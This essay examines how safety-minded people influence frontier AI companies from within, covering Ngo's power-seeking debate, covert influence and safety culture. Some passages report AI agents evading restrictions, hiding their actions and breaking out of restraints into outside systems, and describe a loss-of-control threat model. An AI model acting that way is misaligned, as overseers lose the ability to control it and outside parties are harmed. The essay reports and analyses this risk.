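# Influencing AI companies from within: safety culture, private deals and the ethics of both

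## Why people who fear advanced AI join the companies building it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Many people who believe that such models could one day cause a catastrophe have worked at these companies, sat on their boards or advised their leaders, and a few helped to found them. They hope to make the companies more careful than they would otherwise be. Supporters see this as advocacy, while critics see a small group trying to gain power over an important technology without asking anyone else.

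In AI, "safety-minded" people believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that reducing this risk should come before speed or profit. Many people in the industry accept at least the first belief. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They and their critics disagree about whether reducing the risk should come before speed or profit.

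### The fear of losing control

Loss-of-control risk is the danger that people will build AI systems that are more capable than themselves, pursue goals nobody intended, and can't be corrected or switched off. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave a recent version of the argument about this risk when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His argument in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) combines a claim about speed with a claim about training.

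The claim about speed rests on the fact that AI companies use their models to do AI research. Once models can do all of that research, every improvement in algorithms yields more and better automated researchers, which find further improvements. The loop could still stall, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need computer chips. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that it might have models that can fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano estimates several months to several years.

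The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards its results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, even if the developer did not want it. An agent may score better if it gathers extra resources, evades a restriction or hides what it has done. Christiano writes that this had long seemed possible in theory and that recent incidents suggest it is more than theory. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described a series of cases in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restraints and penetrated outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

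If both claims hold, the systems become vastly more capable before anyone has learned to give them the right goals. Christiano expects that people would then permanently lose control, and that most of them could die. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these figures are a subjective belief and don't come from a precise model, and someone who doubts the feedback loop will put the risk much lower. Still, the figures make the career choices in this debate easier to understand, because a person who sees roughly a one-in-seven chance of disaster within three years will look for whoever can reduce it soonest.

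### Who makes the decisions

The companies building advanced AI make most of the decisions about it. Their managers decide what to train next, whether to release it, how much computing power safety research gets, and when to stop. Outsiders often hear about these choices only afterwards. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). No law required the company to consult anyone about the change.

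Sometimes very few people hold the deciding vote. A committee of OpenAI's board, which now includes Christiano, has the final say on whether the company releases a new model (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share listing and concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

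A well-placed person inside a company can have considerable influence, but competition limits it. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination. He thinks a single developer can still do much in the meantime by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists more ordinary reasons to take such a job. Safety researchers inside a frontier developer may have stronger models to study, more computing power and better collaborators than elsewhere, and people who write safety policies can work alongside those who must follow them. One company's good practice may also spread to others. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules tying more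 capable models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. The guide credits Anthropic's example with some influence on the other two. The timing fits, but the British government was asking companies for such policies in the same period, so the rivals might well have written them anyway.

The guide warns that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, whatever the employee's intentions, and that colleagues and high pay can weaken a newcomer's concern. It also advises readers not to make influence over a company's culture a big reason for joining, though such influence can be "a bonus" for someone who has other useful work to do there. The case for joining is therefore strongest for a fairly small number of jobs in safety research, security and policy, and much weaker for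 the rest.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Many who took this route came through effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with given resources. The movement took shape around 2010 and produced 80,000 Hours. Its members look for problems that are large, that others neglect, and that people can make progress on with reasonable resources. A possible AI catastrophe seemed to fit, since the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on it.

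Effective altruism and AI safety overlap but are not the same. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), which carried the interview, also notes that the movement has no leader and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now distances himself from it, though he was involved in its early days. A person's ties to effective altruism are therefore weak evidence of how they will act at work.

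Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, divides the shared history into three waves. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), which calls its own account very stylized, dates the first wave from 2005 to 2013, when people worked out ideas, largely on internet forums and in Oxford. In the second wave, they began to act on those ideas with money and institutions. The third began when their actions had effects on a national or global scale. Ngo's examples include the launch of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been the movement's best-known donor.

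Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied much of the money for the second wave. A large funder of AI safety work with roots in effective altruism, it made AI risk a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, wrote that year that people had little status or money to gain by working on the problem. The foundation set out to change that by building a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and push for change from within, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). By the middle of 2023, about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups.

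### Safety advocates among the founders

AI safety advocates were also involved in founding "three leading AGI labs", as Ngo (2024) remarked in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Ngo did not name the labs, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description. The advocates played rather different roles in each.

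People who feared advanced AI helped DeepMind get started by providing an introduction and some of the money. Demis Hassabis and his two co-founders had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who warned early about the dangers of AI. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on more than 80 interviews, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much AI safety work, invested later. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's eventual stake at about 1%, which is too little to steer a company. DeepMind's founders shared the worry about AI, and believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.

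OpenAI grew out of distrust of Google, which had bought DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind, lost any influence over it in the sale, and quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity. In late 2015 he joined Sam Altman and several researchers in starting a nonprofit rival. Testifying in 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he could have made it a business but chose not to (Quartz, 2026). As the plaintiff, he was not a neutral witness to his own motives, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Metz and colleagues report that in late 2017 Musk planned to take control of OpenAI and turn it into a commercial operation allied with his car company, Tesla, so someone who fears AI can evidently also want to own it.

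Anthropic began as a breakaway from OpenAI. Amodei, then a senior researcher there, thought a 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and others at OpenAI asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 a group of about 15 set up Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls. Two years later it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

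Fear of what someone else would do with the technology thus helped produce two new competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed to release its own chatbot. Any credit safety advocates get for making companies careful has to be weighed against how much they added to the race, which depends on who would have built these systems without them.

### Inside and outside, culture and deals

The inside strategy tries to reduce AI risk through jobs, board seats or advisory roles at AI developers. The outside strategy uses public campaigns, legislation, journalism or protest. In one week of September 2026, two men who shared a fear of advanced AI but disagreed about which strategy to use provided an example of each. On the Tuesday, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considers irresponsible AI development, Ammon News reported. On the Wednesday, OpenAI announced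 Christiano's appointment.

Some people also move from working inside an AI company to criticizing it from outside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. His authority as a critic came partly from having worked at OpenAI.

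People who stay inside an AI company can try to gradually change its safety culture, meaning the shared habits and incentives that determine whether it notices danger, reports it and acts on it even when that requires sacrifices. Open Philanthropy's pipeline is one such attempt. A few dozen graduates who take the risks seriously, arriving over several years, might change which objections their colleagues treat as normal, though one alone will not redirect a company. This kind of influence requires no signed agreement, and anyone at the company can argue against it.

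A private deal, by contrast, is an agreement among a few people on influence, money or policy, whose terms the people affected do not know at the time. Google made one when it bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI they built. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, and that Google accepted them.

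The public learned of the promised board only through a leak to a news site. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, according to a Guardian article on the Oxford Martin School's website. In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson revealed that the board was based on a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any future AGI. In Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, one person familiar with the transaction said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said all three founders sat on the board, which, if true, casts some doubt on its independence.

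The deal may have been a good one. It was meant to restrain a very large company, and one negotiation secured what years of persuasion might not have. But outsiders could not judge whether the terms were sensible or whether Google was keeping to them.

### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- Late 2015: Musk, Altman and several researchers found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes a large grant to OpenAI.
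- 2021: former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive, only to take him back within days.
- July 2026: 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers call for tools to pace AI development in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).
- September 2026: Christiano joins the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.
- October 2026: Anthropic's filing for a share listing draws attention to its founders' control, in the report by Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.
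- November 2026: Anthropic, now a public company worth $1 trillion, is losing old allies in the safety movement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

### The question in dispute

Influence of this kind may be legitimate advocacy, which any group with strong convictions may attempt, or a covert way of seeking power over a technology that affects everyone. The relevant evidence includes what the insiders disclosed about their aims and agreements, who could refuse them, and what the companies did that they would not have done otherwise.

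## When advocacy becomes power-seeking, and when it becomes covert

Anyone who takes a job at an AI developer in order to change it is trying to gain influence, and so is anyone who lobbies a parliament or raises money for a campaign. In 2024, Ngo published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on a forum for people interested in AI risk, and readers argued at length about whether this counts as "power-seeking". Ngo was working at OpenAI at the time. After readers complained that newcomers to the forum wouldn't know this, he added a disclaimer stating that he worked there and that the company had not reviewed the post.

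### Ngo's argument

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a group can fit it even if its members are selfless and its plans are good. Ngo writes that nobody gets anything done without some power-seeking of this kind. He leaves motives out because outsiders can't check whether someone is gathering money and influence to prevent a catastrophe or for personal gain.

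He gives six examples from AI safety:

- raising a lot of money
- seeking influence inside governments and companies
- trying to control how people shape the values of AI systems
- favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research, or the weights of a model (the numbers that make it work), from release
- recruiting students at high schools and universities

Open Philanthropy's campus pipeline fits at least two of these.

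All advocacy groups seek power to some extent, but Ngo argues that AI safety does so more than most, for three reasons. First, people in AI safety tend to judge actions by their results, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result soon notices that power would help. Second, they feel unusual urgency and responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. Third, the movement focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because of its youth, the abstractness of the risks, and who started it.

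Ngo then argues that the world has strong defences against groups that gather power. People often judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are good. He thinks this habit is useful, since people who want power can usually find a justification afterwards. By 2024, he wrote, AI safety had met several kinds of backlash. Critics attacked the decision to withhold models from the public and the movement's reliance on billionaires, and some journalists treated the movement as a conspiracy. Researchers in AI ethics asked whose values the machines would follow. "Accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, formed a movement around open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Ngo doesn't advise always avoiding such reactions, because the effort often does more harm than the bad publicity. But reputational damage accumulates,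 and an "us vs them" mood makes it harder for either side to find out what is true.

He also expects power-seeking to become riskier. People who took advanced AI seriously early could use their money, time and connections to gain influence that will matter far more if AI keeps growing in importance. But as others realise that control over AI is a form of power, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and safety advocates may lose to them.

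Ngo advises giving more weight to legitimacy and competence. By legitimacy he means work such as informing the public or building mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. Competence matters because worry about AI will probably spread as the systems improve. Whether decision-makers already share that worry will then matter less than whether they can respond sensibly in a confusing crisis. Ngo accepts that a movement that follows this advice will try less hard to get its own people into powerful jobs, and that its ideas will sometimes lose.

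He later added a warning that he thought might be the most useful part. People who believe it is their job to *ensure* that things go well will try to control others, who might otherwise spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them more worried and more eager for control. He would rather they contributed in ways that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates.

In his talk on the three waves of AI safety, published in 2025, Ngo asked what ethics such work requires. The first wave needed people willing to think about consequences others had overlooked. Once they had money and organisations, they also needed firm rules against lying and manipulation, and FTX showed what could happen without such rules. He argued that even firm rules aren't enough in national politics, which has few bright lines, so a shady operator can do great damage without crossing one. People in politics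 have to do the right things for the right reasons, or others won't want to work with them.

Ngo used environmentalism as a cautionary example, blaming it for blocking nuclear power and obstructing clean energy in the United States. He told the audience to take this about 80% as strongly as he said it. One reader who shared much of the criticism still found the framing too partisan to persuade anyone new. Ngo feared that AI safety could do comparable harm, for example by centralising control over AI and so making that control easier for an AI system to seize. He wanted rules with checks and balances strong enough to be trusted both by people who mainly fear anarchy, with dangerous tools in everyone's hands, and by people who mainly fear concentrated power.

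### The objections

One critic of the 2024 post imagined Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to meet someone who can help her get a job in housing policy. Ngo's definition seems to make her a power-seeker, yet hardly anyone would mind what she is doing. Ngo answered that one grain of sand isn't a heap but a million grains are. He was describing a pattern, which Alice would show if she took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find, but not by going to a single event.

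The critic suspected that the problem was clumsy power-seeking, which more skill could fix. Ngo agreed about individuals but not about movements, because a movement that recruits politically skilled people may weaken its original honesty and altruism. His definition holds up against the example of Alice only if power-seeking is treated as a matter of degree. It sets no threshold for how much power is too much, so it is a poor basis for accusing a group of seeking power.

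The comparison with other movements is harder to defend. A sceptical reader listed the Sierra Club (an American environmental group), the Anti-Defamation League, the Fabian Society and several others, and asked how Ngo knew that they sought less power. Ngo replied that he had written "most other advocacy groups", not all, and agreed that movements are hard to compare. He relied on the three reasons and said he would now add the movement's rapid growth. These are reasons to expect a difference, but neither he nor the reader measured whether there was one.

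Some critics of Ngo's post focused on his employer, OpenAI, which was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology humanity had yet invented. One reader complained that much of the "power-seeking" in the post amounted to people trying to stop Ngo and his colleagues from building it. Another compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners, whose advice might be useful but who ought to mention the job. Ngo agreed that AI companies are strongly power-seeking. He said he had concentrated on the safety movement because everyone already knew this about companies and distrusted them for it.

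That explains his choice of subject, but a reader deciding whether safety advocates have too much power still needs to compare them with the companies they hope to restrain. Ngo gave some support to the suspicion about his position in September 2026, when he was independent, by writing that fear of antagonizing OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there. He didn't say that it had shaped the 2024 post.

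Other readers denied that "the AI safety community" was a single body. It would have to include professors such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and organisations at odds with each other. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that maintains the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone. He added that he had taken steps to try to get the effective altruism community to shut down.

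Ngo compared such protests to an Episcopalian insisting that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, since differences that look enormous to insiders can look small to everyone else. He suggested judging by how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they share. He thought most of AI safety counted as one group by both measures, though he agreed that Lightcone sought less power than most. His answer works for describing a movement's overall influence, but it works less well for judging people inside a company, because people can share beliefs without coordinating. Two employees who both fear advanced AI may never have spoken to each other, so a critic who treats them as agents of one movement still has to show that they are working together.

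People disagreed about whether safety advocates had caused the backlash against them. Ngo thought they had hurt their own cause by attacking open-source AI, which gave accelerationists an enemy and helped turn a loose crowd of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. One reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have clashed anyway with people who want to slow it down. A later reviewer of the post went further and argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will polarise unless the electoral system changes, so advocates must trade public attention against polarisation however they behave. Some opposition was probably inevitable, including the political attacks on effective altruism that followed, but the movement's conduct could still have affected how soon its opponents organised and whom they recruited.

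Perhaps the most important disagreement was about whether a strategy that gathers less power could work. One critic didn't expect either broadly competent leaders or a more legitimate movement to prevent disaster. He wanted people with a rare combination of qualities in charge, and wanted their power to come with limits on how they could use it. Ngo suspected that people who think doom is likely tend to overrate strategies that give them control.

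*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a reply to Ngo's later writing, sides more with the critic. It imagines a company where safety-minded staff could win a political battle if they made up half the workforce, but they make up only 5%. In that case they should concentrate on winning over recruits, and telling them to take more responsibility for their power would address the wrong problem. Following Ngo's advice would do little harm if ordinary institutions can cope once enough people are alarmed, but otherwise it could mean giving up the only approach with a chance of working.

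### Four kinds of influence

The definition of structural power-seeking doesn't depend on motive or on whether anyone can see what is going on. An advocacy group that advertises its aims and a faction that hides them may gain the same amount of power and so fit the definition equally well. By 2026 Ngo was putting more weight on the difference. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) he argued that the alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds, because so much of its work had sped up AI instead. He objected to people who care about alignment gaining significant power "under false pretenses" and without the integrity to match, but not to their gaining it at all.

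**Lobbying** means asking public officials for a particular decision. When it is done openly, the official knows who is asking and for what, and many countries require lobbyists to register so that the public can find out too. A lobbyist who works through a front group makes the same kind of request but hides who is paying for it.

**Permeation** was the favourite strategy of the Fabian Society, a group of British socialists founded in 1884. The Fabians tried to persuade non-socialist parties and ministries to adopt socialist measures one at a time. They joined Liberal and Conservative associations, proposed resolutions there and supplied politicians with research. Sidney Webb, a leading Fabian, helped shape the Conservative government's Education Act of 1902.

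The Fabians published their programme in cheap pamphlets, so a minister who took Webb's advice knew what Webb stood for. But George Bernard Shaw boasted in 1892 that he and his friends had pulled wires inside the party organisations, and a Liberal who voted for a resolution at a local meeting may not have known who was behind it. Historians have doubted whether the Fabians achieved as much as they claimed.

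**Entryism** means joining an organisation to redirect it while hiding one's allegiance. For example, a small Trotskyist party called the Revolutionary Socialist League worked inside Britain's Labour Party under the name Militant. Labour's rules did not allow a separate party inside it, so the League's members said they only supported a newspaper called *Militant*. By the early 1970s they controlled Labour's youth wing, and in the mid-1980s they dominated Liverpool's city council. Labour banned the group in 1982 and began expelling its leaders the following year.

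People can be open about their aims and still deceive others about their affiliation. Militant's members, for example, argued openly at every meeting for policies such as nationalising the largest companies, but they hid the organisation that was directing them.

**Regulatory capture** happens when an industry or company shapes rules to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. The term describes a result more than a method. Capture can happen without anyone lying, for example because a regulator depends on companies for information or because its staff hope to work for one later.

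In AI, capture could take several forms. Strict safety rules might benefit the largest developers if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Ngo worried in 2024 that most proposals for AI safety regulation would let safety advocates decide which models to allow. Another participant in the debate, discussing plans to stop dangerous AI projects, objected that people gain almost no extra power by asking a government to act. By September 2026, Ngo thought that the developers had captured the safety movement and that its members had become too afraid of offending the developers to speak plainly.

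### A test for covertness

Four questions help to separate open influence from covert influence:

1. Do the people affected know the aim?
2. Do they know the affiliation, meaning whom the person works with or for?
3. Do they know the terms of any agreement?
4. Can they refuse the result, or reverse it later?

Influence is covert when the people exerting it hide their aim, their affiliation or the terms of a deal. Whether other people can refuse shows how much control they keep, and even an open plan can leave them with very little.

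Whether advocacy is power-seeking or covert depends on who counts as affected. When Google bought DeepMind, both companies knew what they had agreed about an oversight board, but the public did not. Ngo's forum profile named OpenAI as his employer, which was enough disclosure for regular readers of his post but not for newcomers. At an AI company, one has to ask both questions separately for colleagues, managers and the public.

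It also isn't obvious how much candour to demand. One commenter on the opening part of Ngo's 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?*, noted that people who prize integrity disagree about what it requires. Some think it is enough never to lie, while others think one must give people an accurate impression of all the important facts. A ban on lying is too weak, because a careful entryist could hide their aims with true but misleading statements. But employees don't owe their managers a full account of their politics either. A reasonable middle course is to require people to disclose whatever would probably change the other side's decision.

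The following four cases are invented.

| Case | Aim known? | Affiliation known? | Terms known? | Can others refuse or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An avowed safety researcher takes a safety job | Yes | Yes | Usually | The employer can |
| An engineer hides his motive for joining a product team | No | No | No | Only after finding out |
| A funder buys a board seat and publishes the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company can at first, the public can't |
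| Colleagues privately agree how to vote | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the decision |

The safety researcher has written for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, and has now taken a job testing models for dangerous abilities. Her managers hired her partly because of those views. She may hope to stop a launch one day, which makes her structurally power-seeking in a small way, but she deceives nobody and the company can overrule her. Christiano was similarly open about taking a much more powerful position. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he gave his reasons for joining and wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

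If the researcher's contract secretly forbids her to criticise the company, the public may mistake her silence for approval. The company's terms are then covert, even though she isn't hiding her own aims.

Suppose an engineer tells his interviewers that he loves the product, but he wants to delay its launches and has agreed with three friends that each will try to do so from a different team. This is entryism on a small scale. The managers wouldn't have hired him had they known, and their power to dismiss him gives them little protection until they find out. His plan also fails the publicity test, the principle that a plan affecting others is wrong if it could succeed only while hidden from them. If he acted alone, he would still be deceiving his employer, but there would be no hidden group. The case would be quite different if he did the work as asked, kept some doubts to himself, as many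 employees do, and argued openly against a launch when he thought it dangerous.

Suppose a funder pays $50 million for a seat on a developer's board and publishes the whole agreement online, including how long the seat lasts and what its holder may veto. The deal isn't covert, but employees and the public have no vote on it, and if the seat is permanent, the company may not be able to undo the deal either. People who dislike the arrangement object to money buying control over an important technology. Publishing the terms doesn't answer that objection, though it lets them raise it before the funder has used the seat.

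Suppose a nine-member committee must decide whether to release a model. Five members, all open about their fear of AI and their ties to each other, have dinner the night before. If they only discuss their views, they are doing what committee members commonly do. But if they promise to vote together for whatever most of the five prefer, three people may decide for all nine, because three is a majority of the five and five is a majority of the committee. The other four then join a debate without knowing that it can no longer change the outcome.

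If five of a committee's nine members secretly agree how to vote, the damage depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. The committee can release a withheld model later, but nobody can recall one after people have downloaded its weights. If the five announced their pact before the meeting, they would be an ordinary faction, and the other four could try to persuade one of them to change sides.

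## Building safety culture inside a company: methods and results

Most safety-minded employees work several levels below the people who decide whether to release a model. They have influence mainly through everyday practices, such as which tests a team runs, which warnings a manager reads, and whether anyone postpones a launch because an engineer is uneasy. The idea that such habits add up to a safety culture comes from the nuclear industry.

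### From Chernobyl to Columbia

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture" in their review of the accident. In 1991 they defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes that make an organisation and its members give safety problems the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. The experts had at first blamed mainly the plant's operators, who broke several rules during a test, but in 1992 they put more weight on the reactor's design. Soviet specialists had known of the design's dangers and had not properly warned the operators. So a safety culture has to include designers and managers as well as the people at the controls.

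Good safety rules can also fail when people get used to breaking them, as NASA found with the space shuttle *Columbia*. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. But foam had come off on most earlier flights and the shuttles had still come home, so managers had started to think of it as a maintenance problem.

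Engineers asked three times for military pictures of *Columbia*'s wing. Managers didn't get the pictures, and paid more attention to whether the requests had come through the proper channels than to the reasons for them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote but never sent an email that called the decision close to irresponsible and mentioned the NASA posters telling staff to speak up about danger. The managers in charge of the flight were supposed to meet every day but met five times in 16 days. On 1 February *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

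The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe. NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money, and its representatives said little in important meetings.

David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI when he resigned from its safety team in October 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current rules on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026). Yet he thought the underlying problem was the company's culture. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". He wanted AI companies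 to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand a reactor's physics before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published five days before the news of Robinson's resignation, gives this as a reason why safety arguments for AI may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But this uncertainty is also a reason for the wider safety margins Robinson was asking for.

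### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't attend a company's meetings, but they can see some of the results. They can check whether the company postpones a launch after a bad test, whether it reports near misses before a journalist does, and whether employees who object keep their jobs. They can sometimes find out whether a safety team got the money and chips it was promised.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, also sends them a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American government institutes and three independent groups that had tested its models. The testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. This is useful to know, but a careless company could truthfully give the same answer, and much depends on what happened when a tester found a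 problem.

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators often survey their staff anonymously, asking, for instance, whether they would report their own mistakes. No staff survey or interview study of this kind seems to have been published for the frontier AI developers in 2025 or 2026. The public evidence consists mostly of open letters, leaks and individual accounts, many from people who have left. People who leave are probably unhappier than those who stay, and current staff may own shares and have confidential information to protect. ifanr reports that after Robinson's essay appeared, some readers wanted anyone who resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold.

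### How insiders change practice

In 1995 the organisation scholars Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described "tempered radicals", people committed both to their employer and to a cause that conflicts with its culture. They look for small wins, choose when to press their case, and keep up friendships with others who share the cause. Unlike entryists, they needn't hide what they believe. But each side may think them hypocrites, and they can slowly adopt the employer's outlook without noticing. 80,000 Hours warns people who join AI companies about a similar drift in outlook.

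A safety-minded tempered radical at an AI developer might begin with hiring, because every other method depends on having the right people. A team leader can ask candidates what they would do about a failed test and hire those who don't treat the question as an obstacle. The scarcity of experienced AI researchers also helps. When they could command pay packages of as much as $10 million, Lazzaro (2024) suggested in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that a company's safety record might start to affect whom it could hire. If so, managers would have a commercial reason to listen to employees' safety concerns. But careful people may then concentrate at one company and leave another with hardly any.

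Research can make safety measures easier for a company to adopt. A manager who would refuse a test that delays a launch by a month may accept one that takes an afternoon. Ideally for an insider, a safety method also improves the product, so they don't have to persuade anyone to keep it. Such methods can also speed up the race between AI companies. For example, training chatbots on human feedback made them better behaved and much easier to sell.

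Another method is to write rules, which let employees object by pointing to something the company has already agreed to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that developers' policies typically contain conditions for halting development as well as plans for testing and oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An employee who helps write such a document therefore influences what people discuss and what they must explain, though senior managers can still say no.

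Some of these rules may be partly for show. In an online discussion in 2025, a former OpenAI employee described many of the policies that safety advocates had pushed, including some of his own, as mostly "kayfabe", the wrestling term for a staged fight. He thought they were valuable more as signals of concern that required some sacrifice than as protection. Since then, the law has given companies another reason to put rules in writing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. This makes it harder to credit staff alone for any written rule introduced after that date.

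Safety teams find it harder to get computing power than to get a paragraph added to a company policy, because every chip they use is one that a product or research team can't. A promise of chips needs a schedule, a way to count them and someone with the authority to enforce it. Otherwise the team must ask each time it needs chips, usually in competition with a launch.

Employees who object to what their company is doing can argue or quit, options the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. But easy exits can also ruin an organisation, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation then loses their criticism. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue. Hirschman saw a danger in loyalty too. American officials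 who opposed the Vietnam War could justify staying in government by telling themselves that things would be worse without them. But they became recognised doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount.

Speaking up has its own risks at AI companies. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the company's messages about their dismissal had chilled a culture of open disagreement. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said talking to METR was his job.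 Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that the public couldn't judge the matter without knowing what kind of information was involved.

He was right about that, and the company may have had a good reason for the firings that it couldn't make public. But the firings could do damage either way, because an employee who doesn't know where the three went wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

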